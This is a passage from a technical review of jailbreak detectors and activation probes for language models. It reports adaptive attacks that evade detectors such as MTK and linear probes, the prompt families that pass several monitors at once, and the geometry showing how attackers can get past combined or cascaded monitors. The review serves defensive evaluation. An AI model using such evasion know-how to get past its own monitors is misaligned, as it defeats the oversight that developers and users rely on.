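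Nine published kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each, provide a fairer test. RTV detected every prompt of five kinds and 96% of a sixth, but 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. The original JBShield did better on these three, with 98%, 97% and 77%, but it had been given examples of each kind of attack. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and the resulting prompts read like natural text. Derya and Sunar think that PAIR prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts, which would make them similar to the point (1, 1).

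Attackers with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 7% of prompts using the better of two searches, which took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute this to the attacker's conflicting aims, since the changes that stop the model from refusing also make the fingerprint look less harmless. Their explanation is a more specific version of the argument that a probe reads the same activations the model needs to produce its reply. The evidence for it comes from one model and two searches, so a better search might succeed more often.

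### Comparing ranks across layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks instead of Mahalanobis distances. Its detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts the 1,600 reference activations by distance from the new prompt's activation and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 25.5 if 20 harmful requests are closer than any harmless prompt.

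This gives one number per layer, and an isolation forest scores how unusual that list of numbers is. It splits the data repeatedly at random values, and unusual lists end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The developer fits the forest only to lists from harmless prompts, so MTK is an anomaly detector even though its reference bank includes harmful requests.

The researchers ran an adaptive attack against MTK and four other detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On the test prompts, false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 9%.

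| Detector | Basis of the verdict | Attacks detected, Llama 2 7B | Attacks detected, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a fixed refusal direction | 4% | 0% |
| HSF | Small neural classifier | 28% | 0% |
| SaP | Region enclosed by several hyperplanes | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Comparison of gradients | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | Anomaly in ranks across layers | 76% | 85% |

SaP accepts a smaller region than a linear probe using only one of its hyperplanes would, but the attacker still reached that region every time.

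Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 17% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 13% of those on Vicuna jailbroke the model and escaped MTK. For the other four detectors, the averages were 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. Each figure is the attack's success rate multiplied by the detector's miss rate, which is correct only if the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often. Across 27 searches against MTK on Llama 2, the highest estimate was 19%.

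The comparison doesn't show that anomaly detection caused MTK's advantage. MTK was the only anomaly detector in the test, and it also differed from the others in using ranks. Ranks change in whole steps and provide no gradient, so the search had to use a stand-in for MTK's score. Some of MTK's apparent robustness may therefore be gradient masking, as with the multi-layer image defence.

MTK also flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, while HSF flagged 32%. MTK's reference bank included 200 prompts from the same collection as this test, which gave it an advantage. But when the researchers added such prompts to HSF's training data, its false-positive rate on them fell only to 27%, and its detection of jailbreaks dropped from 38% to 23%.

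### A retest on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) retested MTK alongside a linear probe and other detectors on 12 families of published jailbreaks, without an adaptive attacker. It set the detectors' thresholds to give 5% false positives on Dolly, then applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. The linear probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%, so the rise in false positives wasn't limited to anomaly detectors.

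The adaptive test also used Dolly thresholds. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, MTK's Dolly threshold flagged about a quarter of the ToxicChat prompts, so the adaptive test's detection rates of 76% and 85% would presumably be lower at a threshold that real users could tolerate.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat reduced MTK's average detection on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57%. Across the four models, MTK detected 55 to 74% of jailbreaks at the 5% setting and 12 to 37% at the 1% setting. It did better than the linear probe on three of the four models at 5%, but worse on three of the four at 1%.

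### Harmful inputs that both detectors miss

MTK and the linear probe can miss the same jailbreaks. In the retest, this happened with SAA, a family of jailbreaks that attach an odd string of text to a request. The table shows the share of SAA prompts detected at the 5% setting.

| Model | MTK | Linear probe | Share missed by both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
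| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.6% | 0% | 97.4% |

The last column follows from the other two, because even if the detectors caught entirely different prompts, together they couldn't have caught more than the sum of their detection rates. Mistral was the exception, where MTK detected all of the SAA prompts and the probe detected 46.6%. But MTK's result was unstable, and its median over 50 random seeds was only 30%.

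MTK's ranks help explain its misses. On the three models in the table, harmful reference requests ranked ahead of the nearest harmless prompts less often for SAA inputs than for ordinary harmless prompts, so by this measure the jailbreaks looked more harmless than the harmless prompts did. The isolation forest scored the jailbreaks as somewhat unusual, but most of their anomaly scores were too low to flag them. On Llama 2, raising the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased detection from 11.4% to 100%.

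The researchers then replaced some of the harmful requests in the reference bank with SAA-like prompts. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA and lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

A text filter that scores each stretch of a prompt by its improbability caught every SAA prompt on three models and about a quarter of them on Vicuna. It caught only 12 to 25% of all jailbreaks on average, but it used different evidence from the activation-based detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts rather than harmful replies, so some of the missed prompts may have failed to jailbreak the model.

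Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how much an anomaly detector adds when nobody is trying to evade it. They fine-tuned a language model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe (a guard model), withholding seven kinds of failure from its training data. They then fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the guard's final-layer activations on safe conversations and added its weighted distance to the guard's score.

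With Gemma 2 9B and a 1% false-positive rate, average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. That average includes a test set of familiar harm, and without it, average recall over the seven unfamiliar kinds rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Recall rose most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, but only from zero to 1.8% for insecure code.

In a plot of activations from a larger Qwen guard, the failures closest to ordinary conversations, including extreme sycophancy, had the smallest relative gains. This fits their position in the plot, although relative gains can be misleading when the guard alone catches almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations may not preserve distinctions that didn't matter in training. If so, an anomaly detector that uses a guard's activations can miss the same failures as the guard.

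### Transfer from an anomaly detector to a probe

The half-plane and the ellipse suggest that evasion should transfer more easily from the anomaly detector to the probe than the other way. The probe flags few harmless prompts, so most ordinary activations must lie on the side it does not flag. An altered input that lands well inside the ellipse will therefore usually evade the probe too. But an input that evades the probe can be anywhere in the half-plane, most of which lies outside the ellipse.

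Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that inputs altered to evade an anomaly detector also evaded some trained probes. The geometry is consistent with this result but doesn't guarantee it. In the two-dimensional example, the smallest change that gets the prompt at (4, 0) past the anomaly detector moves it just inside the ellipse, to a first coordinate slightly below 3. The probe still flags the prompt there because its threshold is 2.3. In thousands of dimensions, the gap between the detector's boundary and the probe's threshold can be much wider, since the detector may allow a shift of 14.5 standard deviations along the probe's direction.

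Transfer therefore depends on how far the altered activation moves into the ordinary region and on what the two monitors read. An activation that looks ordinary at the end of the prompt does not directly limit the score of a probe that reads the reply. Bailey and colleagues offer a similar geometric explanation, which they describe as speculation.

If the pattern holds more widely, an anomaly detector would usefully supplement a probe, but a probe would add less protection against an attacker who had already evaded the anomaly detector. The probe would still catch many ordinary harmful requests that the anomaly detector misses.

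### False alarms when ordinary use changes

An anomaly detector cannot distinguish a new kind of harm from a new kind of harmless use. JailDAM, a detector for models that process images and text, learns to reconstruct the features of harmless inputs and flags inputs whose features it reconstructs badly. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that JailDAM gave harmless medical images high anomaly scores because its training data contained only general images.

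A new language can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard combined with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Both used thresholds that gave 1% false positives on familiar conversations.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. If 2% of those conversations switched to an unfamiliar language and the detector flagged 98.4% of them, the total would rise to about 29,500. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but enlarge the region in which harmful inputs can pass.

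Updating the data that define ordinary use is a better remedy. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's fitting data reduced the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall on harmful conversations unchanged at 44.8%.

So few examples had such a large effect because the Mahalanobis distance depends on the variance, which a few distant examples can greatly increase. Suppose a developer adds 20 examples at a single new location to 10,000 existing ones. The distance from the new average to that location then can't exceed √(10,000/20), or about 22, however little the existing examples vary. It had no such limit before the update.

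The developer has to notice the new kind of use before correcting for it. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that RTV's clusters and threshold stay fixed after calibration and may need periodic updates as users' prompts change. The developer also has to check that the new examples are harmless, because 20 harmful conversations would extend the ordinary region in the same way.

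## Measuring whether monitors fail together

A second monitor helps only when it catches inputs that the first one misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about layered protection in general. Average detection rates don't show how often both monitors miss the same input, so researchers have to count these joint misses, and the result depends heavily on which inputs they include.

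### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that two monitors miss. Record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two monitors' records on the same inputs. The share of inputs that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For records of 0 and 1, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

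Suppose each monitor misses 20% of harmful inputs. Of 1,000 such inputs, the first monitor misses 200.

| Correlation | Share that both miss | Of the 200, caught by the second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 160 |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second monitor still helps, but much less than it would if the two monitors failed independently. Redundant software shows a similar shortfall. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that combining language models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected under independence.

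In the two-by-two table near the start, probe A missed 60 of 100 prompts, probe B missed 28, and both missed 24. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 17. The correlation between their misses is 0.33.

Correlations between monitors' misses are hard to compare across pairs with different miss rates. If one monitor misses 3% of inputs and another misses 72%, at most 3% of inputs can get past both, which limits the correlation to 0.11. The correlation reaches that limit when the weaker monitor misses everything the stronger one misses, even though a value that low looks like near-independence.

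### Separate attacks, shared inputs and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that the question of whether defences fail together can refer to three different quantities:

- Request overlap: an attacker searches against each monitor separately, and the researcher counts the harmful requests for which both searches succeed. The successful prompts are usually different.
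- Shared failures: both monitors score the same prompts, and the researcher counts the prompts that both miss. The joint miss rate in the formula is this quantity.
- System failures: the attacker searches against all the monitors running together, and the researcher counts the successes.

In a hypothetical example, monitor A flags odd-looking text and monitor B flags text with a harmful meaning. A search for prompts that evade A finds fluent ones that state the request openly, while a search against B finds ones that hide the request behind odd wording. Both searches succeed on the same 80 of 100 requests, so the request overlap is 80%. But each monitor flags every prompt found against the other, so none of these prompts evades both.

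An attacker who faces both monitors needs a wording that is fluent and looks harmless. The other two quantities would be the same whether such wordings exist for 70 of the requests or for none.

The opposite can happen if the search depends partly on chance. Suppose the search against A succeeds only on requests 1 to 50 and the search against B only on requests 51 to 100. The request overlap is zero, but every prompt found against one monitor might also get past the other, which would make all 100 prompts shared failures.

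### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, then repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily. Both are open-weight models from 2023. The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public test set.

The researchers tested seven safeguards, some of which change how the model answers instead of flagging anything. They set any adjustable threshold so that the safeguard blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and searched for inputs that would get past it. The main attack varied the text around each request, and a second, smaller attack used a language model to reword the request itself. Each search ran three times from different random starts. A grading model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if it produced a harmful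 answer.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | What it does | Success rate, main attack | Success rate, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks passages that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks unusual tokens, without using a model | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Middle-layer probe | Linear probe on activations | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Early-layer probe | Linear probe on activations | 0.75 | 0.21 |
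| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation vote | Compares replies to altered copies of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the reply | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Against the main attack, the guard model worked well, the perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no detectable effect. Each search against a safeguard started from prompts already found against the unprotected model, so more total search effort went into it. The two rates of 0.75 therefore don't mean that those safeguards helped the attacker.

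### A baseline for the correlation

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the requests on which the separate attacks succeeded. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, these figures suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

But the researchers also measured the correlation between repeated attacks on the model with no safeguard. The correlations for the three pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty interval around a pair's correlation was typically 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the correlation between any pair of safeguards from the correlation between two attacks on an unprotected model.

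Safeguards that do nothing should produce roughly this result, because attacking a filter that blocks none of the attacker's prompts amounts to attacking the unprotected model again. The result is a good reason to be careful when interpreting raw correlations, but it provides little evidence about whether these safeguards would fail together if they worked.

The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values aren't evidence of diversity either, because the guard failed on only 3% of attempts, which limits how high the correlations can be. The highest value, 0.110 with the likelihood filter, is about as high as the two failure rates allow.

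The results of repeated attacks agree largely because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose two monitors fail independently on any given request, but half of the requests are easy and get past each monitor 90% of the time, while the other half get past each monitor 10% of the time. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 50%, and both miss (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of the time. The correlation between their misses is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between requests.

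Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. Using a second method, a statistical model that gives every request its own difficulty, they estimated the share at 83%.

Positive correlation between monitors' misses raises the joint miss rate, even when it arises because some requests are harder to classify than others. Replacing one probe with a different kind of monitor won't remove the part of the correlation that comes from the requests, so the cause matters when a developer looks for a remedy.

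### What the two probes detected

The middle-layer probe separated the harmful requests from harmless ones on matching topics with an AUROC of 0.933, and blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the main attack. Its average score fell by 66.4 points, and the highest-scoring attacked prompt scored −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

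The early-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.643 for detecting harm and 0.866 for distinguishing two collections of harmless prompts. It had apparently learned more about topic or source than about harm. It blocked 21 of the 100 plain requests. Like the other probe, it blocked none of the attacked ones.

The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, both before (0.646) and after (0.268) controlling for difficulty. This fits the expectation that two probes on one model share weaknesses. But neither probe blocked anything during the attack, so the correlation is unlikely to reflect a shared way of detecting harm that the attacker had to evade.

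### Reading a transfer matrix

To count shared failures, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. They then ran every safeguard on all 800 prompts. The table shows some of the results. Each row is a set of prompts, and each column gives the share that still succeeded against one safeguard.

| Prompts found against | Likelihood filter | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe | Guard model | No safeguard |
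|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Perturbation vote | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| No safeguard | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The last column shows that the high values could arise simply because some monitors blocked few or no prompts, even if prompts found against the filter don't transfer to the probes or back. The filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so their columns are identical to the last column, which is for no safeguard. Their failures therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with having no safeguard. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

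Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the matrix reflects what the safeguards do and shows hardly any transfer of adaptations made against particular safeguards. With the guard excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were found against and 69.5% against the others.

The middle-layer probe had blocked 89% of the same requests in their original wording. It blocked none of the prompts from the search against it and 30 of the 700 from the other searches, or about 4%. Its miss rate therefore rose from 11% to 96% on prompts from searches that did not involve it, which counts as transfer under the definition used here. The likelihood filter's miss rate did not rise, because it had blocked none of the original requests either.

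The seven other searches all built on prompts found against the unprotected model, so they aren't independent confirmations. That shared origin may also explain the result, because searching for wordings that the model will answer could lower the probe's score as a side effect. If so, the attacker wouldn't need any monitor to search against.

### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several combinations in which any member could block a prompt. They left the guard model out of the most informative one because almost nothing got through when it was included, leaving little to compare. They compared each result with the share of requests on which the separate attacks had defeated every member, a figure a developer might use to predict that result.

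| Combination | Measured success rate | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Six, without the guard model | 0.573 | 0.473 | 0.647 |
| Both probes | 0.747 | 0.67 | 0.727 |

The six members together outperformed the best single member by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. The two probes together did no better than either one alone. The prediction was also too low for the three other pairs tested.

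Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members, but luck in the search is a more likely explanation. Interactions could plausibly explain the gap for safeguards that change what the model generates, but not for the probes, which only read activations and blocked none of the prompts found against them. If 90% of searches succeed on a request, six separate searches all succeed on it only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. An attacker who faces six inactive safeguards at once needs only a single search, which succeeds 90% of the time.

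With failure rates of 0.73 and 0.75 and a correlation of 0.646, the formula for the joint miss rate gives the predicted 0.67 for the two probes. Using that correlation is a mistake because it comes from separate searches, and the formula requires both probes to have scored the same prompts. On the 800 shared prompts, the correlation was 0.942, and the formula then gives 0.73, much closer to the measured 0.747. The shared-prompt figure comes from only one of the three replicates.

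### False refusals

With all seven safeguards running together, the same system refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8. When the safeguards ran one at a time, at least one of them caused a refusal on 60 of the prompts.

Overlap between members helps here. Independent false refusals would have affected 81 prompts, and perfectly overlapping ones only 39, the number for the worst single member. The members refused many of the same prompts, which kept the combined figure down to 60. But running them together cancelled this benefit by adding 23 refusals on prompts that no safeguard refused alone.

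Interaction between the refusal prompt and the perturbation vote is a convincing explanation here. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions, and the perturbation vote changes the prompts it answers, so each can affect how the other works. The combined system refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for testing excessive refusal.

### A second attack and a second model

The second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main attack. With so much less searching, it succeeded less often against almost everything. The exception was the guard model, whose failure rate rose from 0.03 to 0.19, close to the 0.22 with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard recognised the text that the main attack put around a request as a jailbreak attempt, while the second attack rewrote the request itself to look harmless.

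The refusal prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the main attack but held the second one to 0.07, the best result of any safeguard. A developer who tested only the main attack would have kept the guard and discarded the refusal prompt. Evaluations must therefore specify the attack when they report how well a monitor works and which failures it shares with others.

On Llama 2, the main attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests with no safeguard in place. The three baseline correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too scattered for a useful comparison. The comparison without the guard was still usable, and the predicted attack success rate was again too low, at 0.013 against a measured 0.063. The best single member did slightly better than all six together, with an attack success rate of 0.053.

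The Llama 2 results also show that a high block rate can be misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it, so its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

### Limits of the experiment

Both models have 7 billion parameters and are three years old. All the attacks were single prompts rather than conversations. The results may not carry over to current models or to probes trained at the scale developers now use.

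Automated grading adds noise, and the grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when given the same reply twice. It also returned no verdict on 240 of 8,003 replies. A second grader labelled most of those 240 harmful, so counting them as failed attacks would have made every safeguard except the guard model look better against the main attack. One of the two researchers labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 79% of a sample where its verdicts had been consistent. When the researcher's labels replaced the grader's, the baseline fell to 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it, so the main finding doesn't depend on the grader.

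The method's most serious limit is that it fails when monitors are good. If a monitor misses 1 harmful request in 100, its correlation with any other monitor depends on that single miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed call measurement in this range an open problem, and it is the range where developers most need an answer. Research on language models as judges gives some cause for concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) finds that monitors become more alike as they become more competent. But good monitors also miss less, so a high correlation doesn't by itself mean many shared failures.

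### Verdicts that change between runs

Part of any measured difference between two probes can come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests processed together (the batch size). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations on two runs.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect with linear and MLP probes for film-review sentiment and spam, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. He varied the batch size and number format and compared each probe's verdicts on the same examples. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When he used 32-bit arithmetic and varied only the batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

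Probes on the reply were less stable, with 2.8% of verdicts changing at the twentieth generated token. Rounding had sometimes changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose next, and the replies then diverged. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched, so most of the changes came from differences in the text.

Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often two runs agree on each example. He also expects safety probes to be more sensitive than his, since they work at low false-positive rates on harder material.

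If researchers in a transfer study score two probes on separate runs of the model, some replies will differ between the runs. Even identical probes will then seem to fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of replies changed when they reran the same prompts with the same settings. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving the activations from a single run and giving them to both probes.

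### Controls for a transfer study

A sound study starts with unaltered prompts that both monitors flag. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to image classifiers, counting only images that every system had classified correctly.

The study also has to separate transfer from general damage to the input. When Wang and colleagues reduced the permitted change to each image from 16/255 to 4/255, the average transfer rate of the most transferable attack fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. The larger changes may have degraded the images for every classifier. They also tested attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label, which general damage rarely does, but that test has no obvious counterpart for a monitor with only two possible outputs. For text, a researcher can require that the altered prompt still draw the harmful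 reply, and can compare it with rewordings of similar size that weren't chosen for their effect on a monitor. If those rewordings evade probe B just as often, the search against probe A didn't cause the evasion.

Every prompt should also go to the unmonitored model. In the matrix above, the no-monitor column showed which safeguards had no effect.

Success rates are comparable only if success is defined the same way for each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 replies was judged harmful, while the second was judged on a single reply. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being judged harmful, at least one of 392 would be judged harmful 98% of the time. A transfer study makes the same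 mistake if it uses the best of many prompts against probe A but tests only one prompt against probe B.

The grader can create a false difference as well. If the true success rate is α, a grader that recognises a share T of successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures reports, on average,

Tα + F(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader's true positive rate T and false positive rate F are 0.9 and 0.3 on the first system but 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Researchers should therefore check the grader separately for each monitor and each kind of attack. Unusual prompts may produce unusual replies that the grader misjudges.

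Attacks also need equal resources when they are compared. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that some claims of superiority no longer held once the competing attacks were given the same information about the target. They also recommend giving attacks equal running time rather than an equal number of search steps, because some steps take longer than others.

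Testing only similar monitors can exaggerate how often monitors fail together. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attack methods on 18 image classifiers of four types and found that earlier work had often overestimated transfer because it had mainly used classifiers of a single type. A study that tests only linear probes on one language model could overestimate transfer to other monitors in the same way. To find out what causes transfer, researchers need to compare pairs of monitors that differ in only one respect. Wang and colleagues attacked two image networks with the same architecture, only one of which had been trained to resist attack. Few alterations transferred in either direction, so the shared architecture wasn't enough to produce transfer.

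One run of each search isn't enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two replicates on Llama 2 seemed to confirm that no pair exceeded the baseline, but that conclusion didn't hold after the third. The number of requests also matters because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Narrowing their typical interval from 0.343 to 0.1 would take about 1,200 requests instead of 100.

A monitor that withstands transferred inputs still needs to be tested with a direct attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), a study of image classifiers, points out that a transferred attack may fail only because the two models have different weaknesses. One defence retested in the study classified 75% of images correctly under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but fewer than 10% under a stronger attack.

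## Combining monitors and what it costs each side

A developer who runs several monitors needs a rule for combining their scores into one decision. A rule that makes evasion harder usually flags more harmless prompts too, so the developer has to make each monitor less sensitive to compensate.

### What an evading input must achieve under each rule

A monitor flags a prompt when its score minus its threshold is positive. For example, an attacker might reword a harmful prompt until the differences for three monitors are +2, −1 and −3.

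| Rule | What the attacker must achieve | Verdict on +2, −1, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can flag | Bring all three scores to zero or below | Flag |
| Majority vote | Bring any two scores to zero or below | Pass |
| Averaged score | Bring the average to zero or below | Pass (the average is −0.67) |

Under the averaging rule, an attacker can offset a high score on one monitor with a very low score on another. The any-member rule prevents this, so the attacker has to evade every monitor.

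In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores every prompt and escalates suspicious ones to a second monitor that uses more. A prompt that the first monitor doesn't escalate gets through however good the second is, so an attacker needs to evade only one of them. But the developer can set the escalation threshold very low because, as Anthropic points out, a false alarm there leads only to a second check. If a prompt scores 8 on a linear probe whose weight vector has length 1, the attacker must shift the prompt's activation by at least 5 to reach a blocking threshold of 3, but by at least 7 to reach an escalation threshold of 1.

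Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score at or below the lower threshold, flags those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. An attacker can therefore evade the cascade by pushing the score below the lower threshold, or by pushing it between the two with wording that the language model misjudges.

The developer also has to decide which prompts to send to the costly monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares sending those with the highest probe scores, the lowest scores, or scores around the median. Choosing the median makes sense if about half of the prompts are positive examples, because the probe is least certain there. In ordinary traffic, however, a prompt with a median score is plainly harmless. If the developer sends only the highest-scoring prompts,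 an attacker who lowers the probe's score avoids the costly monitor altogether. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of unflagged traffic, which gives some protection against this.

### The smallest change that evades several linear probes

Suppose K linear probes read the same activation and any of them can flag the prompt. Scale their weight vectors w₁, …, w_K to length 1. Assume that every pair of vectors has the same cosine c, and that a harmful prompt has the same margin m on every probe. A displacement δ of the activation evades them all if it lowers each score by at least m:

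wᵢ·δ ≤ −m for every i

Let S be the sum of the weight vectors. Adding the K inequalities gives S·δ ≤ −Km. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so |S|·|δ| ≥ Km. Multiplying out S·S gives K terms equal to 1 and K(K − 1) terms equal to c, so |S| = √(K(1 + (K − 1)c)). Therefore

|δ| ≥ m√(K / (1 + (K − 1)c))

The attacker reaches this minimum by moving the activation in the direction opposite to S. Every weight vector has the same dot product with S, so all K scores reach their thresholds at the same point. The table gives the minimum displacement as a multiple of m.

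| Number of probes | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Upper limit | none | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

Lowering the scores of ten perpendicular probes by m each requires moving the activation more than three times as far as for one probe. If every pair of probes has a cosine of 0.5, ten probes increase the distance by only 35%, and no number of probes can increase it by more than 41%. The limit exists because unit vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal a positive c each have a component of length √c along one shared direction. Moving the activation m/√c against that direction lowers every score by m, however many probes there are.

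Charles and colleagues' result implies an even lower limit for well-trained probes. If a prompt has margin m on each probe, and every probe has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the best separator, w*, then a displacement of m/0.9, or 1.11m, directly against w* evades all of them, however many there are.

These figures assume equal margins. With unequal margins, an extra probe can add less to the displacement needed for evasion, or nothing. In the earlier example with margins of 4 on probe A and 3 on probe B, B adds nothing at a cosine of 0.8. At a cosine of 0.5, the smallest displacement that evades both is 4.16, only 4% more than for A alone.

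A majority vote is easier to evade. If ten perpendicular probes flag a prompt only when at least six agree, the attacker has to evade just five, which takes a perturbation of 2.24m instead of the 3.16m needed to evade all ten.

The formula also assumes that all the probes read the same activation, and it measures distance rather than search effort. An attacker has to find words that produce the displacement and still get the harmful reply. A search with full access to ten probes can follow their combined score about as easily as a single score, so a longer distance may take little extra work. But even when the distance is short, there may be no suitable wording. Liu and colleagues' attack, for example, did worse against five layers than against one because edits that lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another.

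### The price in false alarms

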